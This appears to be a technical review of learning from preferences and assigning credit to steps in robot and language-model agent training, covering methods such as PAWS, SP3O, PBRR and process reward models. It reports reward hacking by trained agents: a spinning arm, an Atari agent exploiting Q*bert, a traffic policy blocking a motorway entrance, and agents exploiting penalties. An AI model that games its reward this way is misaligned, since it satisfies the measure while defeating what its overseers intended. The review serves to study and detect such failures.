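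Gao and colleagues also used the same expert-based weights to divide the predicted return, as Verma and Metcalf do with attention. With 100 labels, this version and the additive model both averaged 35 per cent across three tasks, while SPW averaged about 49. With 200 labels, this version averaged 36 per cent, the additive model 32 and SPW 61. Gao and colleagues suggest that the added penalty conflicts with the preference loss. Their weights differed from Verma and Metcalf's, so the test does not refute that method.

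SPW's main limitation is that it needs an expert, whom people learning from bad demonstrations usually do not have.

### Values learned from successes and failures

Recent robot policies often get step credit from a value function, which predicts how well an attempt will go from a given moment onwards. *V-VLAPS* (2026) trains one by labelling every step of an attempt 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. A failed attempt may contain many good steps, but the network is trained on similar states from many attempts, and the average of their outcomes estimates the chance of success from that state.

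Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π\*0.6*, train a value function to predict the expected time to completion from demonstrations and a robot's own labelled attempts. They credit each short sequence of $N$ steps with its *advantage*:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Suppose each step costs 1 point and the robot is folding a shirt with a predicted 40 steps to go, so the value is −40. If it has 25 steps to go ten steps later, the advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5. If it has crumpled the shirt and now has 60 steps to go, the advantage is −30. In a real laundry episode, the value function did assign a negative advantage to the moment when an arm crumpled a folded shirt. Such differences also keep the total fixed. With only a final reward, they add up to the result minus the starting value, as *Knowing When to Ask*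 (2026) notes for language models that use tools.

Amin and colleagues then reduce the advantage to one bit. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" as an extra input. Given the positive label, it can then favor good actions. The method more than doubled how quickly robots completed some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. But the method also added new practice attempts and human corrections, so the gains cannot be credited to the values alone. A comparison with policy-gradient training tested how to use the values, not whether they are better than an additive reward model.

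Other robot policies use similar inputs. *RePO-VLA* (2026) trains on successes, failures and recoveries with a progress value attached to each step, and always sets that value to its highest when the robot runs. According to *ALIGN* (2026), a policy called χ0 gets its advantage from pairwise predictions that account for the task's stage, then reduces that advantage to a good-or-bad label.

Using any of these values to break the tie assumes that the robot's observations contain everything relevant to the result, and that the data include similar states with different outcomes. The values also reflect the policies that produced the data, so a state that a better robot could easily handle gets a low value if earlier robots usually failed from there.

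### The same attempts under two definitions of credit

Crediting improvement instead of the final result can change which actions look good. In the test case, a model sees a picture and writes a program to redraw it in TikZ, a language for technical figures. The computer runs the program and scores the drawing by its similarity to the original, or assigns a score of 0 if the program fails. The model then sees the result and writes a revised program. If the first program scores $S_0$ and the revised one scores $S_1$, the credit for the revision could be the final score, $S_1$, or the improvement, $S_1 - S_0$.

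Suppose a revision raises the score of one attempt from 0.70 to 0.72, and another revision raises the score of a second attempt from 0.20 to 0.60. The first revision ranks higher if credit is defined by final score, and the second ranks higher if it is defined by improvement. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (Tian, Tang and Wu, 2026) compared the two definitions on 8,000 recorded attempts, eight for each of 1,000 pictures. Switching definitions changed the order of 11,693 of the 28,000 pairs of attempts at the same picture (41.76 per cent), and changed which revision ranked best for 74.5 per cent of the pictures.

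The definitions still have the same goal. The first score is fixed before the model writes the revision, so subtracting it leaves the average policy update unchanged. But with only eight attempts per picture, final-score credit often rewards a revision for starting from a good drawing, and the large reordering shows how much noise this adds.

In training, both runs that credited revisions with the final score broke down after about 25 of the planned 125 steps. The programs grew until they hit the length limit and no longer ran, so every score was 0 and the model had nothing to learn from. The run that credited the first program with the final score and the revision with the improvement finished normally. Another run also credited the revision with the improvement, but credited the first program only with its own score, and it broke down at step 82. Each of these was a single run of the same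 8-billion-parameter model, and Tian and colleagues warn that the instability may be specific to their scoring method.

### PAWS: credit stays on the segment

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that the usual approach uses a model for a task it was never trained to do. They give the example of five-step segments with values (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), (5, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (−3, 2, 2, 2, 2), which all add up to 5 despite very different values at each step. A model trained on totals can rank segments well with any of these, but the policy learner then uses the model's values for single steps.

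PAWS trains an additive model of advantage, $A(s,a)$, with the Bradley-Terry loss on recorded segments. It then clones the recorded actions, giving every action in a segment $\tau$ the same weight, based on the segment's total advantage $A(\tau)$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{\tau}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\tau} \exp\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right)\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The learner maximises this sum. The exponential weights come from maximising the average advantage while limiting how far the mix of segments can move from the recorded one. A small $\lambda$ puts most of the weight on a few segments, while a large $\lambda$ weights them all almost equally. Taranovic and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that the weights are about as concentrated as they would be if 10 per cent of the segments had equal weight and the rest had none.

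Suppose a good action is worth 3 and the bad one after it is worth −1, but the model swaps the two values. Their total is still 2. With $\lambda = 1$, weighting each step separately would give the good action a weight of $e^{-1} = 0.37$ and the bad one a weight of $e^3 = 20$. PAWS gives both a weight of $e^2 = 7.4$, so it still copies the bad action, but no more strongly than the good one.

The main test covered ten Meta-World tasks, with simulated labels from an expert policy. The table gives average success rates.

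| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 46% | 57% |
| Additive advantage model with IQL | 49% | 71% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| PAWS model, single-step weights | 40% | 67% |
| PAWS model, segment weights | 51% | 78% |

The last two rows give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the weights. Segment weights score 11 points higher than single-step weights with either 50 or 500 labels. With 50 labels, single-step weights do worse than plain cloning. PAWS beats the IQL baseline by 8 points with 500 labels but by only 2 with 50, and with 50 it also does worse than cloning on four of the ten tasks.

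Intermediate lengths fit the same explanation. Taranovic and colleagues trained a transformer version of the advantage model on 64-step segments, then used it to weight shorter stretches. The success rate fell from 78 per cent with 64 steps to 76 per cent with 32, 70 per cent with 16 and 64 per cent with 8. They also checked how well the trained policies preserved the expert's ranking of segments. The rank correlation was 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with single-step weights, so even the better policy preserved little of the ranking.

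PAWS assumes that quality is roughly constant within a segment, rather than recovering credit for single steps. The experiments suit this assumption because each segment came from one of four policies with different levels of skill. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when bad actions are scattered at random, as in the noisy runs of D-REX. They list segments that mix good and bad actions as a limitation.

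Labels from people gave similar results on two tasks. Ten people each compared 50 pairs per task, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's labels. PAWS opened a door in 86 per cent of attempts, compared with 64 per cent for the IQL baseline. The difference was smaller for pressing a button, which PAWS did in 56 per cent of attempts and IQL in 53 per cent.

### SP3O: no reward model

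*SP3O* trains the policy directly from comparisons of segments. In its robot experiments, fifty simulated judgements of each pair give an estimate $p$ of how often the first segment wins. Reversing the logistic function turns this into a difference in quality:

$$D = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 37 of the 50 judgements favour the first segment, $D$ is about 1.05. The policy update then makes the whole sequence of actions in that segment more likely, in proportion to $D$, with a limit on how far the policy can move in one update. Good and bad actions within the segment get the same credit, so the method relies on many new comparisons to separate them.

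The extra assumption is that judges can estimate, within a fixed error $\nu$, what the current policy would earn after the segment ends. If their estimates are exact, updates from segments point in the same direction as updates from complete trajectories. If not, the segment length $L$ involves a trade-off. When judges view $N$ steps in total and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error in the policy's estimated value is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

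$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(2/\delta)}{N}} + \gamma^{L-1}\nu$$

Longer segments mean fewer comparisons, which increases the first term, but they depend less on the judge's forecast, which reduces the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a million steps, $\nu = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 10.0 for segments of 5 steps, 4.1 for 200 and 6.1 for 1,000. In experiments on HalfCheetah, the best segment length also increased with the number of steps the judge could view.

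SP3O was compared on three simulated robots with three other methods that have no reward model. On each robot, at least one of SP3O's three segment lengths beat all three methods in the longest episodes. These comparisons cannot show whether dropping the reward model helps, because no method tested, including SP3O, has one. SP3O also needs 900 pairs per update when episodes have 1,000 steps and segments have 50. At fifty judgements per pair, that makes 4.5 million judgements over 100 updates, so the method is practical only when a program or another model does the judging.

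*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2025) also trains the policy directly, assuming that the policy should be more likely to produce the preferred trajectory. A trajectory's log-probability is the sum of its actions' log-probabilities, so this version is additive too, and a label on the total still doesn't determine each step's share.

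Their method can also learn from comparisons of two actions in the same state, which label the step directly. In a small grid world with random transitions and partly simulated preferences, it outperformed methods that use a reward model. Comparing actions removes the need to divide a total among steps, but the judge has to know what each action will lead to.

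## Why can a reward that ranks demonstrations correctly still mislead a policy?

Ranking demonstrations correctly tests a reward only on the behaviour they contain, and a policy that maximises the reward can behave very differently. Suppose a robot feeds a person with a spoon, and the true reward at each step is $-|x|$, where $x$ is the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. If the spoon stays in front of the face in every demonstration, the reward $r = x$ equals the true reward at every demonstrated step. It therefore orders every pair correctly, including pairs held back for testing. But a policy trained on it will push the spoon past the mouth, because $r$ is higher at $x = 10$ than at $x = 0$. Better credit assignment across steps would not help, since every demonstrated step already has the right reward.

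Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found nearly this error in a trained network, which rewarded a simulated robot for moving the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. They call it *reward misidentification* when a learned reward predicts unseen comparisons well but produces a bad policy.

### High test accuracy, bad policies

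Tien and colleagues first tested reward learning under favourable conditions. The tasks were Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, Feeding, and Itch Scratching, in which a robot scratches a person's arm. For each task, they trained an expert policy on the true reward, ran it with six levels of noise, and labelled all 52,326 pairs among 324 trajectories by true return. The reward model's inputs included everything the true reward depends on. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is for a policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for one trained on the true reward.

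| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277 / 124 | −27 / 129 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47 / 248 | 1% / 97% |

The bad policy earns more of the learned reward than the good one, so its low true return can't be explained by reinforcement learning failing to find good behaviour. In HalfCheetah, however, with the same amount of data, the good policy had a learned return of 816 and the policy trained on the learned reward had only 191, so the reward was roughly right and the training had failed. HalfCheetah's true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model receives as an input.

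In Reacher, the arm folds up and spins. The reward model correctly ranks a folded arm below one that reaches the target. But fast movement was correlated with slightly higher rewards in the recordings, so the model also gives a small reward for speed, and a spinning arm moves far faster than any recorded one.

More data did not reliably improve the policy. In Feeding, the success rate rose from 6 per cent with 780 pairs to 60 per cent with 52,326. In Reacher, the same increase raised test accuracy from 93.9 to 96.6 per cent, but the policy's true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

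### Distractors, wrong labels and hidden causes

Reacher's true reward depends only on the distance to the target and the effort at the joints. The reward model also received the joint angles, the joint speeds and the target's coordinates. The policy improved almost in proportion to the number of these distractors that Tien and colleagues removed. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward uses.

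Wrong labels also made the policies much worse, and test accuracy did not predict this. One model with a validation accuracy of 99.5 per cent led to a worse policy than another with 98.5 per cent, which had learned from less data. In one experiment, a simulated judge who followed the Bradley-Terry model mislabelled fewer than 3 per cent of pairs, yet adding more of this judge's labels seemed to make the policy worse. T-REX tolerated about 15 per cent wrong pairs on Hopper, probably partly because forward running depends on few features, so a network has fewer to confuse.

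The largest drop came from hiding the food in Feeding, where success fell from 97 per cent to 4 per cent because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. (The 97 per cent comes from a different reward model than the one in the table, probably a larger network.) A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99 per cent of the time, so the robot could feed the patient without seeing the food. The policy failed because the reward model could not learn that the food has to reach the mouth. The same problem arises when a camera cannot show whether a peg is fully in its hole.

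Reward learning failed on Itch Scratching even with perfect labels, no distractors and all the relevant inputs. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved since the last contact and does not press too hard. When the researchers added an input indicating whether a scratch had just happened, performance rose sharply. They suspect that networks learn a few simple cues that hold throughout a trajectory instead of a combination that matters only at certain moments.

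### Calm water and yellow keys

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six small grid tasks, each with a known misleading cue. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves. If the recorded agents walk straight to the goal and stop, the water is calm when they succeed, so a reward model may learn to reward calm water. An agent can then earn reward by standing still anywhere. In the other tasks, the goal is usually in one place during training, or the key is usually yellow, and this changes in the test.

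The proposed remedy, IMPEC, keeps all the judged recordings in one ranked list. The program selects the recording whose rank should be most informative about the reward model's weights, then asks the judge to compare it with recordings in the list until its place is clear. If each answer halves the remaining range, four or five answers are enough to place a new recording in a list of 16, which gives its order relative to all 16.

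On a task with lava, average return rose from 8.7 with ordinary preference learning to 17.7, and on an empty grid it rose from 12.9 to 18.1. It barely changed when the agent had to fetch a key, and every method did badly when the agent had to find a door. The averages depend mostly on how many of the five runs settled on the wrong cue, so the evidence is weak, as the researchers acknowledge.

IMPEC also relies on accurate answers, because one mistake can misplace a recording and produce many wrong pairs. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti kept label noise fairly low in their tests. No method of choosing among existing recordings can help if none shows calm water away from the goal.

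### Pong, Hero and Q*bert

This problem had already appeared with T-REX in 2019. In three of its eight Atari games, the predicted returns for better play did not closely follow the true returns, and the results differed across the three games.

In Pong, Brown and colleagues found that the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner or loser. This may be because the demonstrator lost every game. A game ends when one side has 21 points, so a player who loses 21–15 plays 36 points, while one who loses 21–0 plays only 21. Longer games are therefore better when the player loses. This reverses when the player wins, because a perfect 21–0 win also takes only 21 points. T-REX compared segments of equal length, so the network could not rank them by counting frames, but it could learn to assign high reward to long rallies. A sigmoid also made all the agent's rewards positive, so every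 extra frame added to its total reward. The agent lost by two points on average, which is close to a draw.

In Hero, the agent scored nothing even though the learned reward identified a bad move. The frame with the lowest predicted reward shows the player setting off a bomb that kills him instead of destroying the wall. An agent can avoid that mistake by never using a bomb, but then it never gets through a wall. Brown and colleagues attribute the failure to poor extrapolation and the complexity of the game.

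In Q*bert, the learned reward was similarly poor, but the agent's score was very high. The agent learned to score repeatedly by luring an enemy called Coily off the edge of the board, which no demonstration showed. The score is therefore weak evidence that the reward captured good play. T-REX also scored twice as high in Q*bert with the crowd's labels, even though about a quarter of them were wrong, which again suggests luck.

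### What a reward for staying alive rules out

Brown, Goo and Niekum gave a control agent a reward of 1 for every step it survived. D-REX beat this agent in every game except Pong, so the learned rewards contained more than a constant survival bonus.

The control, which used a flat survival bonus, achieved three quarters of D-REX's gain over the best demonstration in Q*bert, two thirds in Beam Rider, and just over a quarter in Breakout. These fractions don't establish how much of D-REX's improvement came from survival. Its learned reward could have been a survival bonus with a small correction, or one that grew as the game went on, and either might beat a flat bonus.

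The comparison was not quite fair even in Enduro and Seaquest, where the control scored almost nothing, because only D-REX had learned from recordings of an idle player. A fairer control would have given a reward of 1 per step except when the agent was idle. Researchers could also check, without any reinforcement learning, how many training pairs can be ranked correctly by episode length alone.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

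Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, starts from a reward that a person has written and learns only a correction:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{hand}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and records $k$ trajectories from that policy and $k$ from a fixed reference policy. A judge compares every trajectory in one group with every trajectory in the other. The program then refits $g$ from scratch on all the comparisons so far. If the policy has learned to exploit the reward, the exploit appears in the next batch of pairs.

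The loss has three terms. Let $D^+$ be the pairs that the hand-written reward already orders as the judge does, $D^-$ the pairs it gets wrong, and $g(\tau)$ the total correction over a trajectory:

$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\left[g(\tau_1)^2+g(\tau_2)^2\right] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2$$

$L_{\text{pref}}$ is the Bradley-Terry loss for the corrected reward. The next term discourages changes where the hand-written reward was right. Where it was wrong, the program could fix the order by either raising the better trajectory's reward or lowering the worse one's. The last term favours lowering the worse one's by penalising changes to the better trajectory's reward.

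Suppose the hand-written reward gives a bad trajectory 5 and a good one 3. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the good trajectory's reward up as hard as it pushes the bad one's down. If this is the only pair and $\lambda_2$ is 10, the penalty pushes the good trajectory's correction, $g(\tau_{\text{better}})$, back toward zero with a force of $20\,g(\tau_{\text{better}})$. The upward push is never more than 1, so this correction cannot exceed 0.05, and nearly all the change is to the bad trajectory's reward.

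When the hand-written reward is too generous, lowering the reward of an exploit helps exploration, because untried behaviour keeps its high reward and the next policy tries it. With the Bradley-Terry loss alone, the correction raised the reward of whatever the reference policy did, so the new policy copied the reference policy and explored little else.

The penalties do not solve credit assignment, because they apply to the total correction. Without discounting, a correction that adds 3 to one step and subtracts 3 from another incurs no penalty, because its total is zero.

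Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks whose hand-written rewards had known flaws. The baselines learned a reward from scratch, learned a correction in other ways, or kept the policy close to the reference policy.

| Task | Flaw in the reward | What the policy does | Pairs per round | PBRR after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Omits the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 | Ahead of all baselines |
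| Diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Saves money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 | Ahead of all baselines |
| Traffic | Pays for average speed | Blocks a motorway entrance so that traffic already on the road moves fast | 361 | Level with learning from scratch |
| Watering tomatoes | Pays for standing at a sprinkler that makes tomatoes look watered | Stays at the sprinkler | 361 | Ahead of all baselines |

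By the end, PBRR matched or beat every baseline on every task, and its policies were always better than the reference policy. When the researchers repeated the main comparison with nine runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each baseline in at least one round on every task except traffic. Once PBRR had received feedback, no baseline was significantly better.

The tomato task also shows how learning from scratch goes wrong. Trajectories that visited more tomatoes were always preferred, so after 1,800 labels the learned reward function rewarded the agent every time it entered a tomato's square. The agent therefore stayed at one tomato, even though the true reward function rewards only the first visit.

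A program made the 12,482 comparisons of whole trajectories in two rounds of the pandemic task. A person could make fewer by ranking the 158 trajectories in each round, since inserting them one at a time into a sorted list takes about a thousand comparisons.

Collecting new comparisons is not enough by itself. Tien and colleagues also added trajectories from the latest policy and compared them with the old recordings. Over 50 rounds, their policies kept performing badly even though test error stayed low. PBRR instead starts from a partly correct reward and limits what the correction can change. It was also tested on different tasks, so nobody knows how it would do on Reacher or Itch Scratching.

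### When the repair should fail

PBRR can get stuck when the hand-written reward undervalues the best option. Here is an example in the style of one from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, with a single decision and four options:

| Option | Hand-written reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C (reference policy) | 3 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 9 |

The policy first chooses A, loses to C, and the program lowers A's reward below 3. The policy then chooses B, which beats C. The hand-written reward already puts B above C, so the program leaves the reward unchanged, and the policy never tries D. A version of PBRR with extra exploration has a theoretical guarantee against getting stuck like this, but the researchers did not use it in the four main tasks because it is impractical with complex rewards.

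In practice, PBRR also repaired rewards that were too low in places. When the hand-written reward penalised three of the nine tomatoes, PBRR still came close to the best possible result, though it needed more comparisons. It did not come close when the hand-written reward was replaced with a random neural network, which contained no information about the task.

Noisy labels are another limit. The researchers made the simulated judge less reliable, so that it labelled a pair correctly only 75 per cent of the time if it had previously done so 90 per cent of the time. Performance fell in the tomato task, the only one they tested this way.

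The reference policy matters less than one might expect. A randomly initialised one worked about as well, apparently because the reference policy only has to behave differently from the policy that exploits the reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. This guarantee is weak if the reference policy is random, and it assumes that the labels contain no errors and that the comparisons cover everything either policy might do.

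### Which checks catch a misleading reward?

A misleading reward can still rank held-out pairs accurately if those pairs come from the same kind of recordings as the training data, because they do not test the reward on behaviour outside the recordings. Low accuracy on these pairs does show that a reward is bad.

Predicting the returns of play that is better than the demonstrations is a harder test, and it gave warning of problems in Pong, Hero and Q*bert. But it requires the true returns. The recordings of better play in T-REX also came from agents trained on the true reward, so they may not contain the ways to exploit the learned reward that an agent trained on it would find.

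Researchers who know the true reward can measure its distance from the learned one directly, but the result depends on which states they use. Tien and colleagues did this in Feeding with a measure called EPIC, for which lower is better. The reward learned from noisy labels scored better than the one learned from perfect labels on the recorded states (0.136 against 0.165), but worse on the states that the policies visited in training (0.164 against 0.130).

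Inspecting a learned reward model can reveal errors even without the true reward. In Feeding, a map of how each input affected the reward showed that moving the spoon further always increased it, when the effect should have reversed at the mouth. Finding such an error requires someone who knows what the right pattern would be and a map that shows whether each input raises or lowers the reward. The T-REX attention map for Pong shows only which parts of the screen affect the reward. It highlights the ball and, to a lesser extent, the paddles, which looks sensible but doesn't show whether they affect the reward in the right direction.

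Another warning sign is a policy that visits very different states from those in the recordings. Tien and colleagues trained a network to distinguish the policy's states from the recorded ones and used it to estimate the difference, which rose from 4.7 to 45.7 when they hid the food in Feeding. But a policy that outperforms its demonstrators also has to reach new states, so a large difference is only a reason to look more closely. Penalising the difference during training made matters worse, because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

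The most direct check is to train a policy on the learned reward in simulation and have the judge compare its behaviour with trusted recordings, as PBRR does in every round. Anyone watching the Reacher arm spin would see the problem at once. But the judge must be able to see what matters, and the result holds only for about as much training as the policy had. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on their repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, the traffic and pandemic policies stayed as good or improved, but the diabetes policy eventually got worse. They advise training the final policy for the same number of steps as in the repair.

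## How does the problem appear in training language-model agents?

A language-model agent works on a task by alternating between writing text and using tools, such as a search engine or a code editor. An episode is the complete run, including every tool call and reply. Afterwards, a test suite, a program that checks the answer, or a user labels the outcome. *From Reasoning to Agentic* puts one attempt at SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, at 20 to more than 100 turns and at least 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). By comparison, a long solution to a competition maths problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens.

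### Four runs, one success

The usual starting point for training is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, and the program compares each run with the others in its group. If run $i$ has outcome $R_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Suppose an agent tries four times to fix a bug, and only one attempt passes the tests. The outcomes are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt gets −0.58. Every token the agent wrote gets the advantage of its attempt, so training makes all the agent's tokens in the successful attempt more likely and all those in the failed attempts less likely.

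If all four runs began by opening the right file, the updates to that step cancel out, and the agent learns nothing about it from the group. If only one run reproduced the bug before editing, and that run failed, training makes this sensible step less likely. Such errors average out over many groups, as they do over many ranked pairs when training a reward model, but needing so many groups makes learning slow.

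A failed run can contain a lot of good work. *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to find the first mistake in failed solutions to hard maths problems. More than 60 per cent of these mistakes came after the fiftieth step, so GRPO would penalise dozens of apparently sound steps along with each mistake.

When every run in a group fails, the advantages are all zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. An agent that succeeds 5 per cent of the time will fail every run in a group of eight 66 per cent of the time. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at the start of training, every run failed in 9 of 16 groups on household tasks and 14 of 16 on shopping tasks. In long runs, the agent can also keep repeating the same safe actions because the whole-run result is too noisy to show that they are useless.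 An earlier study called this the "echo trap".

### Predicting a run's outcome

GRPO uses the checker's verdict directly in the update instead of learning a reward model, so each new run needs a new verdict. A reward model trained on past verdicts can instead predict how a new run will end. But if it outputs only one number for the whole run, rather than one for each step as in T-REX, it does not solve credit assignment.

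*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) introduces Precog-RM, a model that judges whole runs. It turns each action and tool reply into a list of numbers and combines these lists into one summary of the run. For a new task, it takes a few labelled runs and averages the summaries of the successes and failures separately. It then predicts success or failure for another run according to which average is closer to that run's summary. Across three benchmarks and three agent models, it ranked a randomly chosen successful run above a randomly chosen failed one at the same task between 78 and 95 per cent of the time.

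Precog-RM can predict a run's outcome before the run finishes. Gill and colleagues used it during GRPO training on customer-service tasks to stop runs whose result already seemed clear, and used the prediction as the outcome label. This cut training computation by up to 47.3 per cent, and the agent's success rate stayed within one standard deviation of ordinary GRPO's. The tokens in each run still shared one advantage, so the saving came from producing labels with less computation rather than from better credit assignment. A wrong prediction would also mislabel every step the agent had taken.

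### A critic trained on real coding sessions

Outside benchmarks, there is often no test suite to check whether an agent succeeded. A programmer may talk to a coding agent for hours, change the request, undo some of the agent's work and merge the rest into a project. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 38,241 such conversations and trained a reward model, which they call a critic, on all but 386 of them.

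The researchers first cut the conversations into 151,837 segments. Each segment starts with a user's request and ends when the agent signals that it has finished. The outcome comes from the *pull request*, a proposal to add changes to a project. They traced each pull request back to its commits (saved batches of changes), and each commit back to the segment that produced it, using commit identifiers in the tool outputs. They left a segment unlabelled when the match was uncertain.

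The simplest label is whether the project accepted the pull request. Every segment behind an accepted request then counts as a success, even one whose code the user later deleted. T-REX has the same inherited-label problem with game segments. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured *code survival*, the fraction of a segment's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged version. If a segment produced 200 lines and 150 survived, its score is 0.75. Survival gives each segment its own result, but it is still a rough measure because a user may delete good code when the plan changes.

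Only 4 per cent of the segments had a survival score and 6 per cent had a merge label. To use the rest, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model mark up to 24 features of each segment, such as a misunderstood request, missing tests or a frustrated user. They showed o3 the segment and the user's next message, but not what eventually happened to the code. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict both the features and the outcome.

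The resulting critic scored 0.69 at predicting code survival, compared with 0.65 for a critic trained without the features. On this scale, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A critic trained only on benchmark runs with unit tests scored 0.45. Passing tests seems to be quite different from writing code that people keep, at least as far as a critic can learn either from transcripts.

Wang and colleagues also used the critic to choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The critic's choice passed the tests 73.8 per cent of the time, compared with 57.9 per cent for a random choice and 63.6 per cent for the critic trained without the features. These figures cover only the 148 tasks out of 500 on which some attempts passed and others failed. The choice makes no difference on the others, so the gain over a random choice across all 500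 would be about 5 percentage points.

Much of the gain may also come from recognising which model made the attempt. The critic beat random choice by 14.8 points when the four candidates came from both models, but by only 3.9 points when all four came from Sonnet and 2.6 when all four came from Opus. The sets of tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but a critic that had learned to score the stronger model's style higher would produce this pattern. In a test where the agent stopped at the first attempt the critic scored above 0.5, it beat random choice by 17.7 points and needed only 1.35 attempts on average, but the same doubt applies.

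Wang and colleagues used the critic to select segments for a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate, not as a reward in reinforcement learning. This raised the model's success on SWE-bench from 46.6 to 47.8 per cent, or six more tasks out of 500. Selecting the same number of segments by actual code survival, rather than the critic's prediction, raised it to 50.4 per cent.

### Reward models for single steps

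Researchers can label individual steps instead of dividing the credit for an outcome among them. A reward model trained on the results of whole runs is called an *outcome reward model*, and one trained on step labels is called a *process reward model*. Researchers first compared the two in mathematics, where a person can check a solution line by line.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model to solve school maths problems. When a reward model chose among its answers, a version trained on whether its final answers were right got 16.6 per cent of the problems wrong, and a version trained to imitate people's worked solutions got 14.8 per cent wrong. The difference was larger in the reasoning. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 12.4 per cent contained a faulty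 step when the reinforcement learning had used final answers alone, compared with 3.8 per cent for the best method trained with step labels. The two annotators often disagreed, and the 12.4 per cent figure could be as low as 2 per cent if both had to object or as high as 23 per cent if one objection was enough.

Uesato and colleagues also found that their outcome reward model agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Using it as the reward reduced the share of solutions with faulty reasoning to 5.5 per cent, without any step labels. They caution that this may be specific to the dataset. In simple arithmetic, faulty reasoning rarely gives the right answer, so a network can predict whether the final answer is correct by checking the steps.

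*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and a model based on GPT-4. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, stopping at the first mistake in each. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. It picked a correct solution from many candidates for 78.2 per cent of a set of competition problems. On recent exam questions, its choices were right 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for an outcome reward model and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

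These two reward models were trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test. They used their large process reward model in place of human judges to label solutions for smaller models. When the solutions were identical and only the labels differed, step labels beat outcome labels at every dataset size. The experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it shows that step labels help select a good solution, but not that a policy trained on the scores would improve.

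Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison for tool use in *ToolComp*. Their benchmark has 485 questions that require a chain of calls to tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a weather service. They trained a process reward model and an outcome reward model from Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o supplying the step labels, and used each to pick the best of 30 runs. The process reward model's choice was right 42.65 per cent of the time and the outcome reward model's 23.89 per cent. When the runs came from a fine-tuned agent, the process reward model reached 60.25 per cent and led by about 11 percentage points.

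This lead depends on how the step scores are combined into one score for the run. Nath and colleagues got 60.25 per cent accuracy by using the highest step score. With the lowest, the average or the product, accuracy was between 23 and 26 per cent, well below that of the outcome reward model. Agents often make a mistake, see an error message and recover, but these three methods still lower the run's score for the mistake. The highest-scoring step also tended to come late in the run, so the process reward model's scores probably reflected in part how the run ended. Using the highest score as a training reward would be risky, because an agent could earn it with one high-scoring step in an otherwise useless run.

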